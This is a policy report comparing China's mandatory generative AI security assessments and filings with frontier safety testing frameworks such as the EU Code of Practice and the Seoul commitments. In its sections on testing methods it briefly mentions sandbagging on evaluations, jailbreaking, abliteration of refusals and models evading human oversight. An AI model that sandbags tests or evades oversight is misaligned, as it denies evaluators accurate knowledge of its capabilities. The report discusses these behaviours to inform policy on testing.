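# Whether China's mandatory generative AI security assessments would satisfy coalition testing conditions

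## China's assessment regime, frontier testing and why they are compared

Since 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a chatbot, an image generator or another generative AI service that could sway public opinion. The company assesses its service against official standards and files with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of internet content, data and generative AI. Over the same period, governments and AI developers elsewhere took up frontier safety testing, which examines whether the most capable AI models could contribute to severe harm, such as weapons development, serious cyberattacks or loss of human control over an AI system, and whether the safeguards against such harm hold.

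Suppose a Chinese company has built a chatbot on one of the world's most capable models. The company has assessed its service, the authorities have tested the model, and the CAC has accepted the filing. China then applies to join a coalition whose member states must all test the advanced AI models on their territory for safety. The Chinese delegation offers the filing as proof that China already does this, and correctly adds that Chinese law required the company to run the assessment before launch. One member state asks where the filing shows whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Another asks to see the test results for itself.

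Coalition members have to decide whether the company's filing for its chatbot satisfies the testing condition for entry. The chatbot is only an example, because states join the coalition and members would be judging the whole regime under which the company filed. Their answer depends on what the condition requires and what the Chinese assessors measured.

### Frontier models and severe hazards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry. A model can stop being a frontier model when developers release better ones.

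China was among the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a British-hosted summit in 2023. The declaration, as quoted in ZDNET's *China and US part of multilateral pact to collaborate on AI risks*, defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" and some specific, narrow AI. Because "highly capable" is hard to measure, lawmakers usually rely on the amount of computation used in training instead. In June 2026 the US developer Anthropic proposed that Congress require independent safety testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The rule would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development, Quartz (2026) reported.

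The lists of hazards that such testing should cover overlap considerably. Anthropic's list has biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up the development of AI itself. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 governments and the European Union singled out models that could evade human oversight or help non-state groups towards chemical or biological weapons. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* does not list China among the signatories. The most recent international list is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine heads of state and government, none of them China's, signed on 9 November 2026. The declaration names misuse in cyber operations and in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) fields, as well as risks from growing autonomy and from misalignment,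 meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

The Bletchley list differs in naming disinformation alongside cybersecurity and biotechnology. Disinformation is much closer to what an internet content regulator already polices. The 28 countries also accepted that a country might classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. China's endorsement therefore shows that it recognises frontier risk as a subject, but not which risks it would prioritise.

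### Testing what a model can do

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests the most a model can do in a hazardous field, as distinct from what it says in ordinary use. Suppose the question is how to grow a dangerous pathogen. A tester who checks outputs types in the question, and the model passes if it refuses. A refusal gets in the way of measuring capability, so a capability evaluator may use a version of the model without refusal training, retrain it on a few chosen examples, or give it search tools and many attempts. The evaluator then scores whether the answers would get a person through the steps where beginners usually fail.

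The reason for the extra effort, as the research organisation GovAI argued in its 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, is that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Researchers had repeatedly drawn new abilities out of existing models by retraining them, connecting them to tools or wording the prompt differently. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed for some time, and a record of harmless conversations would be poor evidence that it was absent. Developers accepted much of this argument. METR, a US organisation that tests AI models, compared three companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they provided for evaluations meant to draw out a model's full capabilities, typically during training as well as before and after release.

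An output check and a capability evaluation can give opposite results for the same model. A model with expert knowledge of virology will pass the output check if its answers contain no prohibited content. A weak model that repeats a banned political slogan will fail, even though it could not help anyone build a weapon.

The two kinds of testing partly overlap, because frontier testers also read a model's replies to check whether its safeguards hold, usually while trying to trick it. The governments at Seoul suggested that assessors might consider capabilities, propensities (what a model tends to do) and the robustness of safeguards against attack. Safeguards count for less when a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A user can then remove the model's refusals, a practice called abliteration, while its capabilities remain. The Paris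 signatories acknowledged that risk by name.

### The Chinese institutions

The CAC wrote most of China's AI rules, administers the filings and the security assessments, and leads enforcement. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a survey from a directory of law firms, the CAC began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications in April 2026. The campaign's targets included failure to complete a mandatory filing, so the filing requirement is enforced to some extent.

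A standards body, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), drafts the documents that set out in detail what a company should examine and how. Some English texts, including Legal 500's, call it the National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee. Standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, while those with GB/T are recommendations without legal force, although regulators and companies refer to them widely when they judge whether a service complies.

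The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry, helps write technical standards and works with TC260 on those that concern security. The MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Science and Technology also co-signed the 2023 rules on generative AI, so the CAC leads but does not regulate alone.

The companies subject to these rules include DeepSeek, which was raising money in mid-2026 at a $71 billion valuation, and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* describes Kimi K3 as a match for the top models of OpenAI and Anthropic. That may overstate its capability, but a frontier model need only be near the highest capability, so a coalition concerned with frontier models could hardly ignore Chinese ones.

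### From recommendation algorithms to a national standard

China has no general AI law. The National People's Congress put one on its legislative plans for 2025 and 2026, but nobody has published an official draft. Instead, China has a series of narrower rules, each of which addressed a particular concern and gave the next rule something to build on.

The first regulation took effect in March 2022 and dealt with recommendation algorithms, the software that selects the videos, articles or products a user sees. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* traces it to public anger over price discrimination by shopping platforms and the treatment of delivery workers. It created the algorithm filing, in which companies register the type of algorithm and its field of use, and submit an evaluation they have written themselves. The duty applied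 to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", meaning services that could shape what people think or bring them together to act. Later rules kept this criterion, and it still determines which generative AI services must undergo an assessment.

The CAC then issued rules on deep synthesis in late 2022, which took effect in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" covers text, images, sound and video that software generates or substantially alters. The immediate worry was deepfakes used for fraud. Providers had to label synthetic content, verify their users' identities and, in some cases, carry out a security assessment.

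By then ChatGPT had appeared, and Chinese companies were building similar models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for comment in April 2023. On 10 July it and six other regulators issued the final text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as the Library of Congress recorded in *China* (2023). The measures came into force on 15 August. Article 17 contains the security assessment discussed here. Providers must also keep out content contrary to "core socialist values".

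The regulators loosened the text between April and July. They dropped a rule that would have given companies three months to retrain a model after it produced forbidden content, and they stated that the measures do not apply to research and development or to services closed to the public. A company can therefore train and study a very capable model in China without triggering the measures, as long as it does not offer the model to the public. The authorities then added the large-model filing, which is more demanding than the older algorithm filing because they test the model themselves before release.

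Article 17 requires a company to carry out an assessment, but the criteria came later. TC260 published a technical document setting out basic requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and a draft national standard followed in May. The final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, appeared in 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it under the title *Cybersecurity Technology*. It covers training data, the model and protective measures around the service, and is meant chiefly to support filing, testing and evaluation of services that could influence public opinion. CSET's editors doubt how far the authorities can enforce its stricter provisions while Chinese developers compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

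Asia Society inferred from the first three sets of rules that the government's top priority was to keep control of information. It noted that companies had lighter pre-release duties for other risks; the rules banned algorithmic discrimination, for example, but did not require an outside body to check for it. This is good evidence about the regime's origins but weaker evidence about the present assessment, because Asia Society reviewed the rules as they stood in 2023, before TC260 had published either the technical document or the standard.

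### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the title of the 2025 standard, throughout its text, and in the name of the assessment, *anquan pinggu* (安全评估). English translators have to choose between the two meanings, and their choices differ. TC260's own English title for the standard uses "basic security requirements". CSET's translators chose "Basic Safety Requirements", explaining that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, which they count as safety, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage, which they count as security.

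Translating the Chinese term as either "safety" or "security" can mislead. In English, "AI safety" often refers to risks such as help with weapons or loss of control, so a reader told that a Chinese model has met national "safety requirements" may suppose that testers examined it for those risks. The reader may then think the two regimes are more alike than the word alone can establish. "Security assessment" may instead suggest hacking or political state security, leading a reader to conclude that the Chinese procedure has nothing to do with model safety and to miss any overlap between the regimes.

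CSET's distinction is sensible for translating the standard, but it does not fit the frontier hazards neatly either. A terrorist using a model to make a pathogen is deliberate abuse, which falls under security in CSET's usage, while a model that escapes its operators' control without anyone intending it would fall under safety. Frontier "safety" testing covers both. A coalition would learn little from a Chinese document's title in either translation, and would have to look at what the assessors test.

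### Whether such a coalition exists

No existing coalition appears to make frontier safety testing a binding condition of entry. The closest in wording is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal that Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September 2026 and the Finnish president's office published. Its 22 signatories want mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to do their work. The appeal is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that it creates no mandatory testing regime. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

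The Paris Declaration, seven weeks later, was more detailed. Its signatories, including nine companies, committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". That phrase leaves the choice of standard to each country. Had China signed, the text would not have settled whether other governments should accept TC260's standard. The declaration also does not make testing a condition of joining. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

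Some groupings have a defined membership but focus on matters other than model testing. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, signed a declaration on protecting those chains from coercion, theft and smuggling. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) mentions no duty to test models. China has helped to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists general aims, such as beneficial, safe and fair AI, but no testing requirement.

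The question therefore concerns a condition that states might write and an application that China might never make. Asked about the Pax Silica declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. Even so, before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides would discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI systems.

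## What a coalition's testing condition would ask for

No coalition has yet made frontier safety testing a binding condition of entry, so the wording of such a condition would have to come from documents written for other purposes. Most of those documents apply to companies. Because a coalition admits states, it would have to require each government to guarantee that every developer on its territory meets the duties those documents set for companies.

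Any testing condition has to specify seven things: which models it covers, which hazards the test looks for, what method the testers use, at what stage testing happens, who tests, what follows from a bad result, and what the developer discloses and to whom. A country can do well on some and badly on others, so members would learn little from asking only whether an applicant "tests its models".

### Texts that already contain testing terms

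At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the drafters had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and those companies' absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest.

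More Chinese companies joined later, as MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025 after the UK government updated the list. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI as signatories. In early 2025 it listed both, along with Zhipu, among the signatories that had not yet published the promised framework. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are on neither the original list nor METR's. A coalition therefore could not assume that China's leading developers had already accepted the Seoul text.

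The European Union's rules are more detailed and are backed by law. According to CSET's summary, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet those duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs called it a possible starting point for global standards.

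Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls.

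A coalition could turn to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for testing practice. Governments set up the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name and mandate after a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network does not require testing, but it tries to make its members' tests comparable. In 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which is described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

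Members have also tested models together. One exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). A later one tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian government, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025).

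Proposals from heads of government are closer in form to a coalition's, but they are less detailed. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders' appeal would settle at what stage models are tested and by what kind of tester, but little else. The Paris Declaration leaves safety standards to each country. Earlier, at Seoul, 27 states and the EU had set out to develop shared risk thresholds in time for the French summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

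### Which models and which hazards

The Seoul companies defined frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The AI Act uses nearly the same words for the "high-impact capabilities" that bring a model under Article 55. Read literally, both definitions cover only models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so a developer a few months behind could argue that its model needs no test. A coalition could prevent this by including models "at or near" that level, or by using a computing threshold such as the 10²⁵ operations in Anthropic's proposal to Congress. A threshold is easier to apply, but it becomes outdated as developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation.

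The texts also differ on whether to test a model or a system, which is the product built around a model, such as a chatbot with its filters and instructions. The Seoul commitments cover both. Samwald and colleagues limit their chapter to models, though developers must consider the software a model may be built into. The distinction matters because a chatbot's good results may depend on a filter that is missing when another company builds on the same model.

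On hazards, the Code is the most specific. Every signatory must assess four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents**, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".
- **Loss of control**, meaning that people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence**, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
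- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, drawing on examples that include major accidents, threats to privacy, and "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". The European scheme therefore covers harmful content, but a developer could not assess only that and leave out weapons or loss of control.

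Companies at the Seoul summit promised to deal with "severe risks" but left each company to decide which risks qualified. Ministers at the same summit were more specific, naming weapons and the evasion of human oversight. A coalition that copied the companies' wording would leave open which risks count as severe, and that question matters most when an applicant has different priorities.

### How testers work, and when

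Under the Code, an evaluation must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", which means missing an ability that a determined user could draw out. Testers can reduce this risk by retraining the model, giving it tools or allowing it more computing time. Samwald and colleagues say testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. For example, if the scenario involves a criminal group with programming experience, typing in a few questions does not meet the standard.

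Testers must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could because it detects a test. They should have suitable access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code requires developers to test the safeguards separately against attacks such as jailbreaking, where a user tricks the model into ignoring its restrictions. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations.

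The Seoul text is much looser. Under it, risk assessments should consider a model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work, and companies affirm that they will have internal and external testers attack their models to find severe threats. It does not specify how hard the testers must try. The network's guidance helps with a different problem. Two competent laboratories can get different scores from the same model, for example because one allows a single attempt at each task and the other allows ten. The guidance therefore covers the settings used to generate answers, the scoring criteria, repeated rounds of elicitation and the logs that testers should keep.

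The Seoul companies agreed to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying", and before and during training "as appropriate". The Code requires a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", with lighter tests at chosen points during development. If a developer changes a released model so much that its earlier safety case may no longer hold, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. A condition that required only one test before launch would not cover such changes.

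Testing before release matters most for open-weight models. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can see much less of how people use or misuse them. An order to withdraw the model would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### Who tests, and what a bad result leads to

The Code requires a developer to run its own evaluations and also to bring in "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". The developer may go without external evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already passed a full assessment, which it shows partly through benchmark scores no higher than the older model's. It may also go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

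"Independent" here means having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. But the developer still appoints the evaluator, and an evaluator that wants more work has some reason to please the developer. Lee and Hedlin, writing about US policy, propose that an industry body or a government agency choose and pay the auditors. Under the less demanding Seoul commitments, companies should consider outside results "as appropriate", and the possible evaluators include the companies' home governments.

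A government laboratory is independent of the company whose model it tests, but it belongs to the state applying for membership. That would be a difficulty for a coalition, though not for a company code. Members worried about careless developers might accept the laboratory's findings, but those worried that the applicant would shield its own industry would want a tester from outside the country.

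Both company texts cover what a developer should do after a bad result. The Seoul signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case. Under the Code, a developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

In both cases, however, the company decides where the line is. The Code limits this freedom somewhat. A company must define measurable levels of risk for each of the four named hazards, include at least one level that its model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. It must explain its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but the Code does not require it to wait for the AI Office's approval before release. The full report is due by the time the model goes on the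 market, though the AI Office can accept it up to 15 business days later if the company acts in good faith and supplies an interim report.

Two developers could therefore get the same score on a biology test and make opposite decisions while both complying with the Code. The shared thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul would have addressed this. Without them, a coalition can require that a bad result has consequences, but its members may not agree on which results are bad.

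### What the developer discloses, and to whom

Samwald and colleagues require developers to give the AI Office their report "without redactions", except where national security law demands them. The report must contain all the results needed to understand the risks, explain how the testers elicited and scored the model's performance, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let an official check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a badly run test. The public gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

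The Seoul companies promised to be publicly transparent, except about dangerous or commercially sensitive details. They would still share those details with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, so a Chinese developer would share them with Beijing and a US developer with Washington. The arrangement does not entitle other governments to see them. Other coalition members would not automatically receive the European reports either, because the AI Office handles them under the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

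Sharing test results across borders carries some danger, since a good set of questions about pathogens is itself hazardous and readers can use a published jailbreak. In an article that AISI summarises, Canada's AI safety institute proposes "selective disclosure", in which evaluators openly state a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive datasets and details of attacks. A coalition could do the same in routine reports and let a few cleared experts see the withheld material.

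### Procedural, substantive and verifiable readings

A clause such as "members shall ensure safety testing of frontier models" could be read in at least three ways. It could mean that the applicant's law must require a test before release (a procedural reading), that the test must cover named severe hazards (a substantive reading), or that other members must be able to check the result (a verification reading).

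| Element | Procedural | Substantive | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Hazards | Not needed | Needed | Needed to check a substantive claim |
| Method | Not needed | Needed | Needed, in enough detail to repeat or audit the test |
| Stage | Needed | Not strictly needed | Needed to check a procedural claim |
| Who tests | Not needed | Matters for skill and access | Needed |
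| Bad result | Not needed | Needed if the aim is to stop dangerous releases | Not needed |
| Disclosure | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, to other members |

The procedural reading also requires a binding law, which none of the seven elements provides. This reading is the easiest to apply, because a lawyer can check whether it is met by reading the statute. It is also the least informative about safety, because a government could satisfy it by requiring a test unrelated to safety.

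Under the substantive reading, the condition has to specify how to test as well as which hazards to test for. Unless it requires testers to try to elicit the model's dangerous capabilities, checking that a chatbot refuses to give a nerve agent recipe could count as a test for chemical weapons.

A state could satisfy all three readings and still allow a dangerous model to be released. Its law might require a thorough test, its laboratories might find that the model gives real help with a weapon, and it might show the results to every member before release. Because the clause only requires testing, members who want a bad result to stop a release need to add a separate requirement.

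### A US developer with no federal duty to test

Anthropic is a useful test of the standard because its practice differs so much from what US law requires. In September 2023, companies began publishing policies on how they would evaluate severe risks. In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies, including Anthropic, that had voluntarily adopted such policies. According to Lee and Hedlin, no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about dangerous capabilities or safety incidents. Some states have passed laws on incident reporting, but bills such as the FRONTIER Act have stalled in Congress.

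Anthropic does well on hazards and method. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practice with the EU Code, records that for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the company varied the amount of computing allowed in its cyber evaluations and reported some results in weapons-related evaluations over five attempts at a task. Both steps make a test less likely to miss an ability. These details come from the company's own account, so they are better evidence of how it tested than of how thoroughly it tested.

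A country whose law required "a safety assessment" before any release, and specified nothing more, would meet the condition on the procedural reading. The United States would not, because Anthropic could stop testing without breaking a federal rule. The substantive reading would reverse these results, because Anthropic's tests address cyberattacks and weapons, while the hypothetical law might not produce any such tests.

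The company's record also does not show that its US competitors test their models, and a coalition would be admitting the whole country. The US government is poorly placed to supply that evidence. Lee and Hedlin report that the federal testing centre, CAISSI, has an annual budget of only $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, although US developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one. The White House accord on superintelligence, which leading companies signed in 2026, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it seems to leave most of the testing to them and does not oblige them to report to a regulator.

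The result is mixed under the verifiable reading. Anthropic has signed the EU Code, so it must give the AI Office a full report on models it sells in Europe. A European member could therefore learn more about an American model through European law than through US requirements. Members outside the EU would not have this access. The United States belongs to the institute network, but AISI names the other nine members, and not the United States, among those that ran the third joint exercise.

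### How the choice of text changes the answer

A coalition that took all seven elements from the EU Code would set a very high bar. CSET judged that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices", so some of the coalition's founders might not meet their own condition. Even so, the Code's terms are precise enough for members to debate, and they are already used to judge companies that never signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) applies them to DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as well as to US developers.

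An applicant could more easily meet a condition modelled on the Seoul commitments. They let companies choose the hazards and thresholds and share information privately with their home government. A state whose regulator privately received test results could say that its developers had disclosed what they promised. The standards requirement would be even easier to meet under the Paris Declaration, since a national authority can recognise its own standards.

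The network's joint exercises would set a different standard. Testing whether a model follows safety rules in ten languages mostly means reading its replies, which is much closer to China's content-security review than a weapons evaluation is. A coalition that defined frontier safety testing by those exercises would give credit for output testing, which the Code treats as only one part of the work.

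The answer could also depend on whether the condition covers manipulation. The Code lists it with weapons and cyberattacks, while the Seoul ministers did not include it in their examples. The Code's definition concerns a model's ability to persuade people, often over a long conversation and without their noticing, which a test for banned statements would not measure. Still, a country that regulates AI services for their influence on public opinion could claim with some justification that it is already working on this hazard.

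## How a Chinese AI service is assessed and filed before release

Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures requires the security assessment in a single sentence that does not explain how to carry it out. The CAC and its provincial offices worked out most of the procedure later and published little of it. The regulation does not mention the large-model filing, so a coalition lawyer would not learn of it from the text alone.

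### What the Interim Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China's rules cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that uses generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content. They also cover companies that offer a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Article 2 exempts organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public.

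Article 4 requires providers to uphold core socialist values and keep out material that Chinese law prohibits, such as incitement to subversion or separatism, advocacy of terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". Providers must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, and take steps to make the output more accurate. The article does not mention dangerous capabilities. Its ban on content that endangers national security might cover instructions for a weapon, but an official applying it would still judge the service's output.

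Article 17 keeps the criterion from the 2022 algorithm rules. Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and complete the algorithm filing. The criterion does not depend on the model's capability or the amount of computing used to train it, so even a weak chatbot can need an assessment.

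The law firm Morrison Foerster identifies the "relevant state provisions" as 2018 rules that apply to online services such as forums, blogs and chat rooms. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes TC260's 2024 technical document as the standard for the Article 17 assessment of generative AI. SESEC also says companies submit their assessment report when they file.

English accounts of Article 17 differ on who carries out the assessment. The Library of Congress summarised the article as a duty to "apply to the CAC for a security assessment", but in the translation that AGORA reproduces, providers carry out the assessment themselves. The Chinese verb, *kaizhan* (开展), supports the translation. The provider writes the assessment, and any official testing is additional.

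Article 17 also does not itself require the assessment to come before release. The algorithm filing, which it mentions in the same sentence, is due within ten working days after a service starts. The requirement to finish before launch must therefore come from the provisions Article 17 refers to and from how the CAC applies them. A coalition that used the procedural reading would need to examine both as well.

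Article 19 lets regulators inspect AI services. A provider must explain on request where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and must give technical help. Officials and outside assessors must keep confidential any commercial or state secrets they learn. Other coalition members could not simply ask an assessor for a company's results, because the assessor may not unlawfully disclose these secrets.

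The penalties in Article 21 mostly come from other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Violations can also lead to police penalties or prosecution. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, lists a January 2026 appeal hearing in what it describes as the first Chinese case in which AI service providers were sentenced to prison over obscene content.

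The government may give the assessment a firmer legal basis. In July 2026 the CAC published a revised draft of China's general rules for internet information services, open for comment until 2 August. The draft would require a security assessment of every internet information service with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization, according to the state broadcaster's news report *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (央视新闻, 2026). The rules are an administrative regulation, which ranks above the Interim Measures. But the draft again refers to "relevant state provisions" for the details, so it would strengthen the duty without specifying what assessors should test.

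### What the April 2023 draft would have required

The draft text, AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), was stricter in several ways. Article 6 required a company to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering a generative AI product to the public. The draft did not limit this duty to services that could influence public opinion, although it named the 2018 rules as the procedure to follow.

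The draft also required output to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final text requires "effective measures" to make output more accurate and reliable. Regulators also removed a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and the power to end a service permanently, though they can still suspend one. The law firm Han Kun (2023) concluded that the final version was more tolerant of immature services and put more emphasis on encouraging innovation.

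The most important change for frontier testing is the exemption for research and development, which the draft would have covered. The draft's rules on training data and discrimination, among others, would have given regulators authority over development. But the draft would not have required a security assessment of a model that stayed in the laboratory, because Article 6 applied only when a company offered a product to the public.

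### The algorithm filing and the large-model filing

The algorithm filing, the older of the two procedures, is mostly paperwork. The deep synthesis rules extended it to companies that supply technology to other providers, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by Han Kun lawyers. One model can therefore have two algorithm filings. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as the provider of a consumer app and again as a technology supplier to business customers.

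The Interim Measures mention only this filing. The most detailed account in English of the later and much harder large-model filing is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor, read the official documents and, between April and June 2024, interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. One of them said of the legal position, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

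Regulators did not use the name "large-model filing" at the time. The main outward sign of a separate procedure was that the CAC published these filings in a different place. The name has since become official. Beijing's notice of new filings in October 2026, reproduced in 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), lists a telephone number for large-model filing enquiries.

### One chatbot's route to release

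Suppose that the Chinese company in the opening example is ready to launch its chatbot. It would usually complete the algorithm filing first. For the large-model filing, it assesses the chatbot against TC260's criteria, which include question banks and pass marks, and writes a report. According to Bit Wise, the application includes these attachments:

- the security self-assessment report;
- the service agreement that users accept;
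- the rules that workers followed when they labelled training data;
- the list of keywords that the service blocks;
- the set of test questions used in the evaluation.

The company then creates test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office so that testers can use the chatbot before its public release. If they are dissatisfied with its answers, the company retunes the model and they test it again, which can take several rounds. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the provincial office announces it and the CAC adds the service to a national list. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in the product.

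Some of the lawyers said that provincial offices test the models, while others said they only forward the documents to the CAC in Beijing. Practice may vary by province. The lawyers also disagreed on whether a company can start the large-model filing itself or has to wait for the CAC to request it. Some had heard that the CAC used outside agencies to test models, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. Without their names, a coalition could not judge whether the testers had the skills to evaluate a model's knowledge of biology or its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

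The CAC has not published what the official testers look for. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to be central. These interviews are reasonable evidence of the main focus in 2024, but they do not rule out additional tests for particular models.

In February 2026, Beijing city officials said that individual guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Two months is longer than the EU Code's 20 business days, but the average may include time for paperwork and retuning, so it does not show how long testing took.

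Contact with the regulator seems to continue after release, much as it does for online platforms. Article 17 requires providers to update their filings, but in September and October 2026 the CAC accepted 133 new services and recorded a change to only one filed service. AI companies revise their models often, so either most revisions do not count as changes to the filing or companies submit them in some other way. If companies can usually revise a model without a new test, the assessment does not meet the EU Code's rule on changed models.

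### Registration or licence

Angela Huyue Zhang and Matt Sheehan, two scholars of Chinese AI policy, have described the system in nearly opposite ways. Zhang, as Bit Wise quotes her, reported that lawyers had observed that many companies were "merely required to register their security assessment filings" with local CAC offices and did not need a licence. Sheehan wrote that regulators had made registration more like licensing by "withholding their official acceptance of registrations until they felt satisfied" with a model's safety and security.

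If Zhang is right, the authorities keep a register of services but have little control over which ones the public can use. If Sheehan is right, they can stop a release, and could stop the release of a model with dangerous capabilities if they tested for those capabilities.

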